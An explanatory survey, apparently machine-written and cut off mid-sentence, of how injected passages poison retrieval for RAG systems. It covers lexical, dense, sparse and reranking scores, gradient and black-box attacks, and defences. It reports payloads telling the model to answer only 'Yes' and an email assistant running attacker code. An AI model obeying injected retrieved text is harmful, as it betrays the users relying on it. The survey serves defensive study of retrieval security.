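# Dense, lexical and hybrid retrieval under adversarial passage injection

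## How search systems score passages and what an injected passage must do

A search system scores each passage in a collection by how well it fits a query, then ranks the passages by score. Anyone who can add text to the collection can write a passage meant to score high. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that 50 injected passages did not mislead BM25, the standard method of ranking by shared words, on any test question. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) found BM25 the most vulnerable of the three retrievers it compared.

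Both findings can be right because the two teams used different methods to write their passages, and a method that raises a passage's score under one formula may have no effect under another.

Much of the interest in these attacks comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question with the help of passages fetched from an outside collection. The operator can update the system's knowledge by changing the collection, without retraining the model, but the answer then depends on whatever the collection holds. The operator splits documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a retriever scores the passages and sends the best k to the language model along with the question. An injected passage that ranks below the top k never reaches the model, and k is small compared with the size of the collection. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues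 (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, searched about 21 million passages of 100 words each from Wikipedia and treated 20 to 100 as the usual range for k; Pereira and colleagues used 2, 3 and 5.

### Scoring by shared words

Under BM25, a form of lexical retrieval, a passage earns points for every query word that it contains:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N}{n_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_{t,d}}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L_d}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+f_{t,d}}$$

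Here N is the number of passages in the collection, n_t the number that contain the word t, f the count of t in passage d, L_d the length of that passage, and L_avg the mean passage length. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight. A word found in one passage out of a thousand weighs three times as much as a word found in one out of ten. Some implementations use a variant, log((N − n_t + ½)/(n_t + ½)), which is negative for a word in more than half of all passages.

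The second factor accounts for repetition and length. The saturation constant k1 sets how quickly further occurrences of a word stop mattering. With k1 at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives a factor of 1, two give 1.38 and ten give 1.96, and the factor never exceeds 2.2. At k1 = 0, only the word's presence counts. The length constant b runs from 0, where length makes no difference, to 1, where BM25 divides the word count by the passage's length relative to the average. *Okapi BM25*, a textbook page from 2008, recommends a k1 between 1.2 and 2 and a b of 0.75 when the constants haven't been tuned. Karpukhin and colleagues tuned them and chose a k1 of 0.9 and a b of 0.4.

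Under this formula, an attacker soon gains little by repeating one query word, because the score from each word is capped. Each additional query word that the passage covers adds to the score separately.

### Scoring by learned vectors

Exact matching fails when question and answer use different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that names the actor who played "the villain Sauron". The two share no word for the role. Dense retrieval gets round this by turning each text into a list of numbers, a vector, with a neural network trained so that questions and the passages that answer them end up with similar vectors. In Karpukhin and colleagues' system, DPR, one network encodes the query and another the passage, each into 768 numbers, and the score is the inner product of the two vectors:

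$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

The operator can compute all passage vectors in advance, then answer each query by encoding it and running a nearest-neighbour search. Instead of the inner product of the query and passage vectors, many dense models use the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors. The two scores are the same when both vectors have length one.

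On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR placed a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, another question set, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to DPR's 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspected two causes: SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions after seeing the passage, so the two shared many words, and the questions came from only about 500 articles. An attacker can create the same overlap by writing a passage with the question in mind.

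### One query, two passages

Suppose a user searches for "who wrote Hamlet" in a collection of a million passages with a mean length of twelve words. The genuine passage reads "Shakespeare is the author of Hamlet, a tragedy set in medieval Denmark" (twelve words), and the injected one reads "Who wrote Hamlet? Marlowe wrote Hamlet" (six words). "Who" occurs in 100,000 passages, "wrote" in 10,000 and "Hamlet" in 1,000, so with natural logarithms the three words weigh 2.30, 4.61 and 6.91. In this example, k1 is 1.2 and b is 0.75.

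The genuine passage contains one query word, once, and has average length, so its second factor is 1 and its BM25 score is 6.91. The word "author" adds nothing because it isn't in the query. The injected passage has half the average length, which reduces the length-adjusted constant in the denominator from 1.2 to 0.75. Its single "who" contributes 2.30 × 2.2/1.75 = 2.89. "Wrote" and "Hamlet" occur twice each, for a factor of 4.4/2.75 = 1.6, and contribute 7.37 and 11.05. The total is 21.3, about three times the score of the passage with the right answer. Adding six words that aren't in the query would bring the injected passage to average length and lower its score only to 18.1, so the attacker has room to include a message.

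If the dense model used vectors of two numbers instead of 768, the query might be (0.6, 0.8), the genuine passage (0.8, 0.6) and the injected passage (0, 1.5). The query's inner product with the genuine passage is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and its inner product with the injected passage is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.20. The injected vector has length 1.5 and the other two have length 1, so its cosine with the query is only 0.80, compared with 0.96 for the genuine passage.

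| Score | Genuine passage | Injected passage |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.91 | 21.3 |
| Inner product | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Cosine | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The injected passage scores higher under the inner product because its vector is longer, even though the genuine passage's vector points closer to the query's direction. Under cosine similarity, the genuine passage ranks first. These vectors are invented, and only experiments can show where a real dense model places a passage that copies the question.

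### Token vectors, learned word weights and rerankers

A single vector has to stand for the whole passage. Multi-vector retrieval keeps one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, compare every query token with every passage token, keep the best match for each query token and add these up:

$$S(q,d)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;E_{q_i}\cdot E_{d_j}$$

In the Hamlet example, the token "wrote" could closely match "author", a match that BM25 ignores. ColBERT scales every token vector to length one, so each query token can add at most 1 to the score under cosine scoring. Khattab and Zaharia gave each query 32 vectors, padding short queries, so the maximum score is 32. As with BM25, a passage that matches one part of the query extremely well still misses the points for the rest.

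Learned sparse retrieval stays with words and lets a neural network set their weights. In its main example, SPLADE, the network gives for each token position i and each vocabulary word j a raw number h_ij for how strongly that word bears on that position. *PROSPER* (2026), a paper on product search that builds on SPLADE, gives the weight of word j as

$$w_j=\max_{i}\;\log\left(1+\text{ReLU}(h_{ij})\right)$$

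where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is the inner product of the query's weights and the passage's weights, so only words with a positive weight on both sides count. The logarithm damps large values much as saturation does in BM25: a raw value of 9 gives a weight of 2.3 and a raw value of 99 gives 4.6. During training a penalty pushes most weights to zero, as *Understanding Wacky Weights* (2026) describes, and this keeps the index small enough for fast lookup.

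A word can receive weight without appearing in the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a document about "neural networks" that gets weight for "deep learning". Similarly, the genuine Hamlet passage might get weight for "wrote". The versions of SPLADE handle repeated words differently. According to *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025), the first version added up the damped values over all positions, and a variant from the following year takes the maximum. Each additional position that supports a word can therefore raise its weight in the first version, while in the variant ten equally strong positions count no more than one. Repetition may still change the raw values, because the network computes each of them from the surrounding text.

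All these methods encode or index passages before the query arrives. A reranker of the cross-encoder type works on the pair. It takes the query and the passage as one joined input and returns one number,

$$r(q,d)=f_{\theta}(q,d)$$

where f is a neural network with trained parameters θ. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) contrasts this with encoders that process the two texts separately: in the joined input every query token can interact with every passage token. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, trained the language model BERT to output the probability that a passage is relevant, and used it to reorder up to a thousand or so candidates from BM25.

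Rerankers require too much computation to score every passage, so they run as a second stage. Khattab and Zaharia measured 10.7 seconds to rerank a thousand passages for one query with BERT-base, against 61 milliseconds with ColBERT. An injected passage therefore reaches the reranker only if a faster first stage retrieves it. In hybrid retrieval, that first stage merges a lexical ranking and a dense ranking.

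### What the attacker can and cannot do

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets out the threat model that most of this research shares. The attacker can publish text that the system will index, but cannot change the user's query, the existing documents, the retriever's parameters or k. Zhong and colleagues point to Wikipedia and Reddit as places where anyone can publish such text, and they distinguish the attack from data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a model's training data.

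The injected passages are few. Zhong and colleagues added at most 500, less than 0.02% of the collection. Sung and colleagues added five per query in their basic condition, which came to 0.10% of SciFact (scientific texts) and 0.14% of NFCorpus (medical texts), both small collections.

Within these limits the attacker's task at the retrieval stage comes down to one inequality. At least one injected passage a must outscore the genuine passage that would otherwise hold the last of the k places:

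$$\max_{a\in A}\,s(q,a)\;>\;s_{(k)}(q)$$

where A is the set of injected passages, s the retriever's score and s₍ₖ₎ the k-th highest score among the genuine passages. The bar is relative. It falls as k grows, and it is low for questions on which the collection has little to offer. The same injected passage can clear it for one query and miss it for the next with an almost identical score.

Attacks differ in how many queries their passages must rank high for. In a many-query attack, a few passages must rank high for a broad range of queries, including ones the attacker has never seen. Zhong and colleagues aimed for this, building their passages from a set of training queries and measuring success on held-out ones. In a query-targeted attack, which Pereira and colleagues and Sung and colleagues tested, the attacker writes passages for one known or guessed query and does not care how they rank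 for others. A handful of passages per query may be a tiny share of the collection but still a concentrated attack on that query, so the share alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box knowledge has access to the retriever's parameters and can compute how changing each token would change the score. Zhong and colleagues needed this access to the model they were attacking. Their passages made for one dense model succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of queries against a closely related model, and on none against a model from a different family.

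An attacker who knows only the query can write a passage to inject without access to the retriever. Pereira and colleagues had a language model write an encyclopedia-style paragraph that opened with the question and a false answer, then repeated the question's key terms.

How much of a query an attacker knows depends on the query's length as well as the number of known words. Sung and colleagues let the attacker know two or four words of the query, excluding very short and very common ones. Two random words made up 28% of the usable words in an average SciFact query, but 80% on NFCorpus, where the average query has only two or three usable words. In another condition, the attacker picked the query's rarest words, which also requires some knowledge of how often words occur in the collection.

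The 2023 and 2026 studies differ in both the range of queries attacked and the attacker's knowledge. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues attacked many queries with white-box knowledge of a dense model, whereas in 2026 Pereira and colleagues targeted specific queries, knowing only the queries themselves.

### Retrieval success and answer success

An injected passage in a RAG system has two jobs: to be among the k passages, and then to change the answer. Each has its own measure. The retrieval success rate is the share of queries with at least one injected passage in the top k:

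$$\text{retrieval success rate}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\left[T_k(q)\cap A\neq\varnothing\right]$$

where Q is the set of test queries, T_k(q) the top k results for q, and the bracket counts 1 if the two sets share a passage and 0 otherwise. The answer success rate is the share of queries for which the language model gives the attacker's answer.

An injected passage can be retrieved without changing the model's answer. Suppose that k is 2 and that both Hamlet passages reach the language model. One of them names Shakespeare, and the model very likely learned the same from its training data, so it may well answer "Shakespeare". It may also decline to answer because its sources conflict.

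Mixed evidence of this kind is common in tests. Sung and colleagues injected five passages per query on SciFact and searched with a hybrid of BM25 and an older vector method. At least one injected passage reached the top ten for every query, and for 54.7% of the queries the top ten also held a document that human judges had marked as relevant. Sung and colleagues ran no language model, and they warn against reading their exposure figures as attack success rates. Pereira and colleagues ran two language models, and the choice between them shifted the answer success rate by about 17 percentage points, more than any other factor in their regression, even though the language model does not affect what the retriever returns.

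A language model that gives the attacker's false answer also has not necessarily received an injected passage, because it can make the same mistake without one. An answer success rate therefore means little without knowing how often the model gives the same wrong answers on the clean collection.

The term "attack success rate" has two meanings in the literature. Zhong and colleagues use it for the retrieval success rate, which Sung and colleagues call target exposure and Pereira and colleagues call Poison@k. Pereira and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of answers that are the attacker's. An attack success rate of 80% can therefore mean that four in five queries returned an injected passage or that four in five answers were the attacker's.

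## Testing dense retrievers with gradient-optimized passages

In the white-box attack by Zhong and colleagues, one short text had to rank high for many questions the attacker had never seen. This was easy against some dense models and hard against others.

### Building a passage from gradients

The attacker sorts the training queries into groups with similar vectors and writes one passage per group. For a group G, the passage a should have the highest possible average score:

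$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{q\in G}E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(a)=\bar q^{\,\top}E_P(a)$$

where q̄ is the mean of the group's query vectors. The two sides are equal because the inner product is linear, so the attacker is really looking for a text whose vector reaches as far as possible in the direction of q̄. Grouping helps because the mean of similar queries lies close to all of them.

The attacker starts from an ordinary passage in the collection and replaces one token at a time. Scoring every token in the vocabulary at every step would take too long, so the attacker uses the gradient to find the direction in which moving a token's input vector would raise the average score fastest. The attacker shortlists tokens whose vectors lie far in that direction, scores each one exactly with the model, and puts the best one into the passage. This technique, called HotFlip, was first used to attack text classifiers.

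Gradient-based optimization suits dense retrievers because their score is continuous. Almost any word replacement moves the passage's vector slightly, so an attacker can accumulate thousands of small gains, including from words with no obvious connection to the queries.

The optimized passages read as gibberish because the objective doesn't include grammar or meaning. The encoder assigns a vector to any string of tokens, and the search keeps whatever raises the score. One passage for a group of basketball questions contains the run "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk". Russell was a player and the Bulls are a team, but most of the other words have nothing to do with the sport. Starting from natural text makes little difference. When Zhong and colleagues started from placeholder tokens instead, the success rate of ten passages against one model fell only from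 98.1% to 95.8%.

An attacker who wants to spread a message has to keep part of the text fixed, which makes the attack less effective. On that model, a single passage reached 11.7% of queries when it began with a sentence about chemtrails, compared with 84.2% without the sentence. Ten passages that began with the sentence reached 59.6%.

### How far the results spread

Each adversarial passage in the main experiments had 50 tokens, and k was 20. The queries came from Natural Questions, which has a collection of about 2.7 million passages, and from MS MARCO, a set of web searches with 8.8 million passages. Zhong and colleagues attacked five retrievers: Contriever, trained on unlabelled text; Contriever-ms, which is Contriever further trained on MS MARCO; ANCE; DPR-nq, trained on Natural Questions alone; and DPR-mul, trained on several question sets.

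Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code. They averaged the results for one passage over five runs but did only one run for 50 passages, because each passage took about four hours of GPU time. The table gives retrieval success rates on Natural Questions.

| Retriever | 1 passage, 2023 | 1 passage, 2025 rerun | 50 passages, 2023 | 50 passages, 2025 rerun |
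|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR-mul | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

The main finding holds up. A single passage was enough against Contriever but useless against DPR, and even with 50 passages, DPR-nq still returned only genuine results for most queries. With 500 passages, however, the attack success rate in the original study exceeded 50% on all five models.

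Contriever-ms is the exception. Li and colleagues suspect a misprint in the original 0.5% and got no reply when they asked. A single misprint would not explain the rest of the row, or the result on MS MARCO, where 50 passages reached 34.9% of queries in 2023 and 95.3% in the rerun. The discrepancy also affects explanations of the spread, because training on labelled questions now seems to protect a model from single passages much less than the 2023 figures suggested. It took Contriever from 84.2% to 0.5% in those figures, but only to 48.4% with the new value.

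Making passages longer than 20 tokens helped the attacker little. Against Contriever-ms, 50 passages of 10 tokens succeeded on 63.5% of queries, and success stayed near 80% for lengths of 20, 50 and 100 tokens. Li and colleagues cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes by computing the gradient once for the mean query vector, as the equation above allows. Their version also outperformed the original code against DPR and ANCE.

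### Other collections and other models

Zhong and colleagues built passages against Contriever using Natural Questions queries, and these passages were also retrieved in collections on other subjects. With fifty of them injected, at least one was retrieved for 94.1% of queries on FiQA (financial questions), 97.2% on Quora (questions from the website), 76.1% on SCIDOCS (scientific papers) and 69.6% on ArguAna (arguments).

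One possible reason is that the new queries resemble some of the training queries. To check this, the team matched each test query to the nearest training group and injected only that group's passage. On HotpotQA, whose questions are also about Wikipedia, success fell only from 100% to 97.9%. On SCIDOCS it fell from 76.1% to 28.6%, so most of the successes there had depended on passages written for other groups.

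Li and colleagues tested an attacker who had no access to queries and built passages to resemble the collection's own texts. Injecting passages equal to 0.01% of the collection's size reached more than 80% of queries on both ArguAna and FiQA with either Contriever model. For ArguAna, which has 8,674 passages, this meant injecting one passage. The same attack had minimal effect on DPR and on Dragon+, a newer dense retriever.

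Zhong and colleagues found that passages optimized for one model showed almost no transfer to others. Li and colleagues later tested passages made for each of seven retrievers on the other six, and most success rates were 0.0%. They suspect that the passages depend too closely on how one model represents individual tokens.

An operator can't rely on this if the model is public. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025) note that MiniLM-L6, a small open retriever, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025. An attacker who guesses that a system runs it can download the same weights.

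### The part played by vector length

When a retriever scores passages by inner product, an attacker can raise a passage's score by turning its vector toward the query vector or by making the passage vector longer. Lengthening the vector works better for an attack on many queries, because no single direction is close to a wide range of them.

Li and colleagues measured the lengths of passage embeddings on ArguAna. With Contriever, genuine passages had an average length of 1.69 and injected ones 8.51. If a genuine passage has a cosine of 0.6 with the query, its score is 1.69 × 0.6 = 1.01, leaving out the query's own length. An injected passage matches that score with a cosine of only 0.12, which is nearly a right angle. With Dragon+, the average lengths were 65.65 and 70.87, so the injected passage would need a cosine of 0.56 and would have to be almost as relevant as the genuine one. Length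 would also explain the SCIDOCS result, where passages ranked high for unrelated questions.

Zhong and colleagues tested a direct remedy, which is to cap the length of every passage vector at a constant α:

$$E_{\text{clip}}(p)=E_P(p)\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\alpha}{\lVert E_P(p)\rVert}\right)$$

The cap α scales longer vectors down to length α and leaves shorter ones unchanged. (The formula printed in the paper has the fraction upside down and would make long vectors longer.) On Natural Questions, with Contriever and 50 injected passages, a cap of 1.75 cut the attack's retrieval success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%. Retrieval accuracy, the share of queries with a relevant passage in the top 20 when there is no attack, fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. As the cap approaches zero, all vectors end up the same length and the ranking becomes a cosine ranking, which gave a success rate of 0.0% and an accuracy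 of 49.8%.

This is a large gain for a loss of about three points of accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues report no attack that optimizes passages against the capped score. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran a similar test on Contriever-ms, using a filter that removes any passage whose vector is longer than the longest genuine one. The filter worked against their standard passages. When they added a penalty for vector length to the attacker's objective, ten injected passages still reached the top ten for 9.6% of unseen queries on a chosen subject. That is far below the attack's success rate without a filter, so the length check greatly weakens the attack but does not stop it entirely.

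### Whether cosine scoring is a lasting answer

Under cosine scoring, only direction counts, and this puts a ceiling on a many-query attack. Scale n query vectors to length one and let c be the average cosine between two different queries. The best average score that any passage can have is then the length of the mean query vector:

$$\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q_i,a)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)c}$$

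If c is 0.04, as it might be for questions on unrelated subjects, the ceiling for a large n is about 0.2, and genuine passages will usually score higher. If the queries all concern one subject and c is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.71. For a single query the ceiling is 1, so under this formula an attacker targeting one known query only has to find the right words.

Ben-Tov and Sharif built a stronger gradient-based search, GASLITE, which replaces several tokens per step, and tested it on nine retrievers, five of which use cosine similarity. Each passage opened with a fixed harmful message, and the attack optimized only the text after it. When the attacker knew the query, one injected passage ranked first for every one of about 50 test queries on all nine models. The older HotFlip attack had reached the top ten for only 35% of queries on E5 and 27% on GTR-T5, both cosine models. Much of HotFlip's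 weakness came from optimizing a list of tokens when an attacker can only publish text. When the retriever splits that text into tokens again, the result can differ from the optimized list. Retrievers that withstood the 2023 code may therefore have done so because of this flaw.

GASLITE succeeded less often when the attacker knew less about the queries. In one test, the attacker saw half of the queries on one subject, such as Harry Potter, and added ten passages to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. On six of the nine models, at least one injected passage reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries, averaged over eight subjects. When the attacker targeted queries on all subjects, injecting 100 passages got at least one into the top ten for only 5% to 20% of queries on most models, and injecting a single passage did so for none.

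To test whether a better search would change this, Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted the ideal vector for each query group, the group's mean, directly into the index instead of searching for text that would produce it. In the single-subject test, GASLITE had already achieved most of what these vectors could. A cosine model's remaining resistance therefore comes mainly from how its vectors are spread out, and only slightly from the difficulty of finding suitable words.

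Models differ in how widely they spread texts across the embedding space. An off-topic message had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with the queries on E5 and 0.02 on MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that models like E5, which pack texts into a narrow part of the space, were easier to attack, though they treat this as a correlation. Genuine passages also score higher in a crowded space, so an injected passage needs a higher score to outrank them. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether crowding helps or hurts the attacker overall.

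Two further tests used cosine models under conditions closer to those of a working system. The first loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application that retrieves with MiniLM by default, along with ten passages from the earlier experiment. The attack had not used these questions or this collection, and the application split the text into new chunks. An injected passage still reached the top three for 65% of 20 questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative about the character, as the attacker intended. In the second test, which used E5 and a collection full of text about real phone brands, ten injected passages promoted an invented brand. The brand then appeared in the top ten for 76.2% of unseen phone-buying queries, up from none.

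The attack also succeeded against newer models when the query was known, reaching the top ten every time on Qwen3-Embedding, GTE-ModernBERT and Stella. Qwen3-Embedding and Stella are built on large language models. In the single-subject test, Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the older models on average. Stella was slightly less vulnerable, though Ben-Tov and Sharif think a search better suited to larger models could change that.

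### Attacks without the model's parameters

Many operators use a commercial embedding service whose parameters are secret. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, showed that a query-targeted attack doesn't need gradients. Their attacker sends texts to the service, uses the returned vectors to score trial prefixes, and gradually favours the tokens that score well. The attacker then puts the resulting short prefix in front of the payload, in this case an instruction to the language model to answer only "Yes".

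The team injected one passage per query, scored passages by cosine similarity, and counted an attack as successful if the injected passage reached the top five. Across 11 collections with 100 queries each, a ten-token prefix succeeded for 94.1% of queries on average. The average fell to 63.0% with five tokens and 28.4% with three. Without a prefix, the payload never reached the top five. On FiQA, success was close to perfect for all eight embedding models tested, including services from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, and the attack cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per query.

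Attack success depended on the score of the fifth-best genuine passage, which an injected passage has to beat. The size of the collection made no visible difference. MS MARCO was the hardest collection to attack, with a 74.0% success rate. The fifth-best genuine passage there scored an average of 0.82 for queries on which the attack failed and 0.75 for those on which it succeeded. On NFCorpus, where every attack worked, the average was 0.64. An operator can measure this score on a clean collection to find out in advance which queries are most exposed.

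These passages also transferred between models far better than the HotFlip ones. Prefixes built with OpenAI's model reached the top five for 74% of FiQA queries on average over the eight models, and only Contriever was below 60%. Other pairs did worse, and prefixes from the smallest Qwen3 model reached the top five for 10% of queries on OpenAI's model. The passages probably transferred better because a prefix for one query tends to contain words related to it. For a question about a fantasy series with enslaved worlds and alien species, the search produced a jumble that included "Worlds", "enslaved", "Alien" and "Fantasy", and any competent embedding model will connect those words with the question. If so, the passages also have some lexical overlap with the query, although Chang and colleagues did not test them on hybrid retrieval or with a reranker.

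Retrieving the injected passage did not guarantee that the attack would succeed. In a test with an email assistant based on GPT-4o, the injected email ranked in the top five for all ten questions. The assistant ran the attacker's code in 4% of trials when it worked as a single agent and in 72% when several agents shared the task.

### Defences inside the retriever

Because optimized passages look like gibberish, an operator might filter them out by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2 perplexity separated their passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly.

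How well perplexity separates adversarial passages from clean ones depends on the retriever under attack. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) reports an average perplexity of 143 for clean documents. On Natural Questions, documents with HotFlip tokens had a perplexity of 5,726 when the target was ANCE and 989 when it was Contriever, but only 113 for multilingual E5, which is below the clean average. Attackers can also adapt. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack kept most of its success on E5 after they added fluency to the objective, and Chang and colleagues used a simple change to bring the perplexity of their passages below that of clean documents.

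Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that work on the retriever's scores instead. RAGPart relies on the fact that a piece of a document usually has a vector similar to that of the whole. It cuts each document into N fragments, encodes them separately and averages the vectors in every combination of k fragments. Each combination gives a separate ranking, and RAGPart retrieves the documents that appear in the most rankings.

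With N = 5 and k = 3, there are ten combinations. If two fragments contain the attacker's tokens, three of the ten combinations include both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that one bad fragment does no harm once averaged with two clean ones, so only these three combinations count as poisoned, and the clean majority determines the result. With three bad fragments, seven combinations contain at least two, and the guarantee fails.

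The assumption is doubtful for retrievers that use the inner product, because a fragment with a very long vector can dominate the average. The paper describes such vectors as hard to produce, but Li and colleagues found that injected passages on Contriever had vectors five times the normal length (8.51 versus 1.69). Even one third of such a vector is longer than a whole genuine one. Capping the length of fragment vectors before averaging would prevent this.

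At query time, RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs, masks one short span of tokens at a time in each, and scores the document again. If masking a span lowers the score by more than a set threshold, the span stays masked, because a few tokens with that much influence are suspicious. The retriever then ranks the resulting documents and keeps the best.

In tests on Natural Questions and FiQA with four retrievers, both defences lowered the retrieval success rate of four attacks, two based on HotFlip and two that produce readable text. RAGPart lowered it slightly more, but RAGMask did less damage to normal results. RAGPart needs a separate index for each combination, ten in the example above, while RAGMask runs the encoder many times for every query. The attacks targeted the ordinary retriever, so the results don't show how well either defence would work against passages optimized for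 the defended one.

Both defences look for a small part of a document with too much influence on its score. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that these defences can't stop a false document that is on topic. For the query "what is the capital of France?", the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" is relevant by any measure of similarity, and a retriever can't detect that it is wrong.

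## Why the same passages fail against BM25

Zhong and colleagues also ran two tests against BM25. In the first, they added 50 passages optimized for Contriever to the Natural Questions collection and searched it with BM25. Fifty such passages had reached 99.4% of queries under Contriever, but they reached none of the 3,452 test queries under BM25. In the second, they optimized new passages for BM25 itself. They again grouped the training queries by their Contriever vectors and looked for the passage with the highest average BM25 score in each group. The search ended with passages that repeated a single token, such as "what" 50 times. Fifty of these passages also reached no queries.

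The first result is weaker evidence for BM25 than it looks, because passages made for Contriever also failed against dense models from other families. The second test is more informative because the attacker optimized for BM25's scoring formula. That formula explains both results and shows when they stop applying.

### The most a passage can score

Because the factor for repetition stays below k1 + 1, a passage's score has a ceiling that depends only on the rarity weights, idf(t), of the query words it contains:

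$$\text{BM25}(q,d)<(k_1+1)\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\text{idf}(t)$$

If the passage and the query have no words in common, the score is exactly zero.

One of the training queries is "what is dutch elm disease and how does it spread". Suppose that k1 is 1.2 and that the rarity weights are 3 for "what", 5 for "dutch", 9 for "elm" and 4 for "disease". A passage that only repeats "what" scores less than 3 × 2.2 = 6.6, however many copies it contains. With fifty copies, a passage of average length scores 6.4. A passage of the same length that contains "dutch", "elm" and "disease" once each scores 5 + 9 + 4 = 18.

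These weights are illustrative. With natural logarithms, a weight of 9 means that about 330 of the collection's 2.7 million passages contain "elm". An average-length passage gets 9 points from that word alone, so most of the 330 would outrank the attacker's passage.

Other common settings of k1 don't change this. The ceiling for "what" would exceed 18 only if k1 were more than 5, and the usual values lie between 0.9 and 2. Some implementations leave out the factor k1 + 1, which lowers all scores in the same proportion and so doesn't affect the ranking.

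The BM25 result depends on the cap on repetition. If a search engine multiplied the rarity weight by the word count, 50 copies of "what" would score 150 and beat the passage about Dutch elm disease. Some engines use one plus the logarithm of the count instead. Fifty copies would then score 14.7, but the score has no ceiling, and 149 copies would pass 18. An operator whose keyword search uses either formula can't rely on the BM25 result.

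An attacker could also try to match almost any query with a very long passage that contains thousands of different words, but BM25's length correction lowers the score of such a passage. If "dutch", "elm" and "disease" each occur once in a passage ten times the average length, together they add only 3.8 points with b at 0.75. They add 6.7 with the constants that Karpukhin and colleagues chose (k1 at 0.9 and b at 0.4), and the full 18 with b at 0. Splitting documents before indexing also breaks up such a passage.

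### A published passage, word by word

Zhong and colleagues print the Contriever passage for the group that includes the Dutch elm question, along with three other questions from the group: where in a plant the Calvin cycle takes place, what a shunt in the brain is for, and why laboratories use the protein BSA as a standard. The four questions contain 32 different words, of which only "what" appears in the passage.

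The word "what" appears once in the passage and in two of the four questions. Li and colleagues report an average passage length of 79 words in this collection, so BM25 scores a 50-word passage slightly higher for being short. With the weights above, the passage scores about 3.5 for each of the two questions containing "what" and zero for the other two.

The paper prints six such passages, each with four questions from its group. The overlap is small in all of them.

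| Subject of the four questions | Words shared with the passage |
|---|---|
| Basketball | "rookie", "how" |
| Songs and guitarists | none |
| Lakes, governments, judges, an earthquake | none |
| Biology and medicine | "what" |
| Population figures and records | "is", "what" |
| Film and television | "who" |

"Rookie" is the only shared word related to a subject. The full groups are much larger than four questions, averaging about 2,700 training queries across 50 groups, so each passage probably shares words with many other questions in its group. Under BM25, however, a shared word raises a passage's score only for queries that contain it.

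In a dense model, one word can help a passage match a whole group of questions. The biology passage includes "cell", "nervous", "heart", "chain" and "coiled". An encoder is trained on large amounts of text in which these words appear in passages about biology, so they probably move the vector toward all four questions at once. Under BM25, "nervous" adds nothing to the score for a question about the brain unless the question contains that word. The word "elm" would raise the BM25 score for the one question that contains it, but it would help little in a passage that has to match thousands of questions.

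BM25 also has no equivalent of the long vectors that helped the attack on Contriever, because a word can add only a limited amount to a passage's score, and only for queries that contain it.

Many of the passage's tokens are word fragments, because dense encoders split rare words into pieces and the optimizer can choose any piece. The biology passage contains "cular", "rdial" and "ctric", which look like the ends of words such as "molecular", "myocardial" and "electric". The encoder was trained on longer words containing these pieces and may associate the pieces with the same subjects. A standard BM25 index stores whole words, so "cular" doesn't match "molecular". Stemming, which strips word endings so that "diseases" matches "disease", doesn't help when the beginning of the word is missing.

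BM25 can also miss real words when they are joined to other fragments. The passage for the song questions includes "deadlineanalysis" and "tornadolusion", and a BM25 search for "tornado" would miss the second. Attacks on newer retrievers built on large language models produce similar text. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) describes optimized passages of 50 tokens that often mix scripts and languages, which leaves even fewer words to match an English query.

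An operator who builds the BM25 index from the encoder's tokens would probably lose some of this protection, because word fragments in the passage could then match fragments in the query. Fragments that occur in many words would have low rarity weights, though, so the attacker might gain little.

### Why the search settled on "what"

The passages optimized for BM25 consisted of real words that occur in many queries, and they failed for a different reason. For a group of queries G, the average BM25 score of a passage a is

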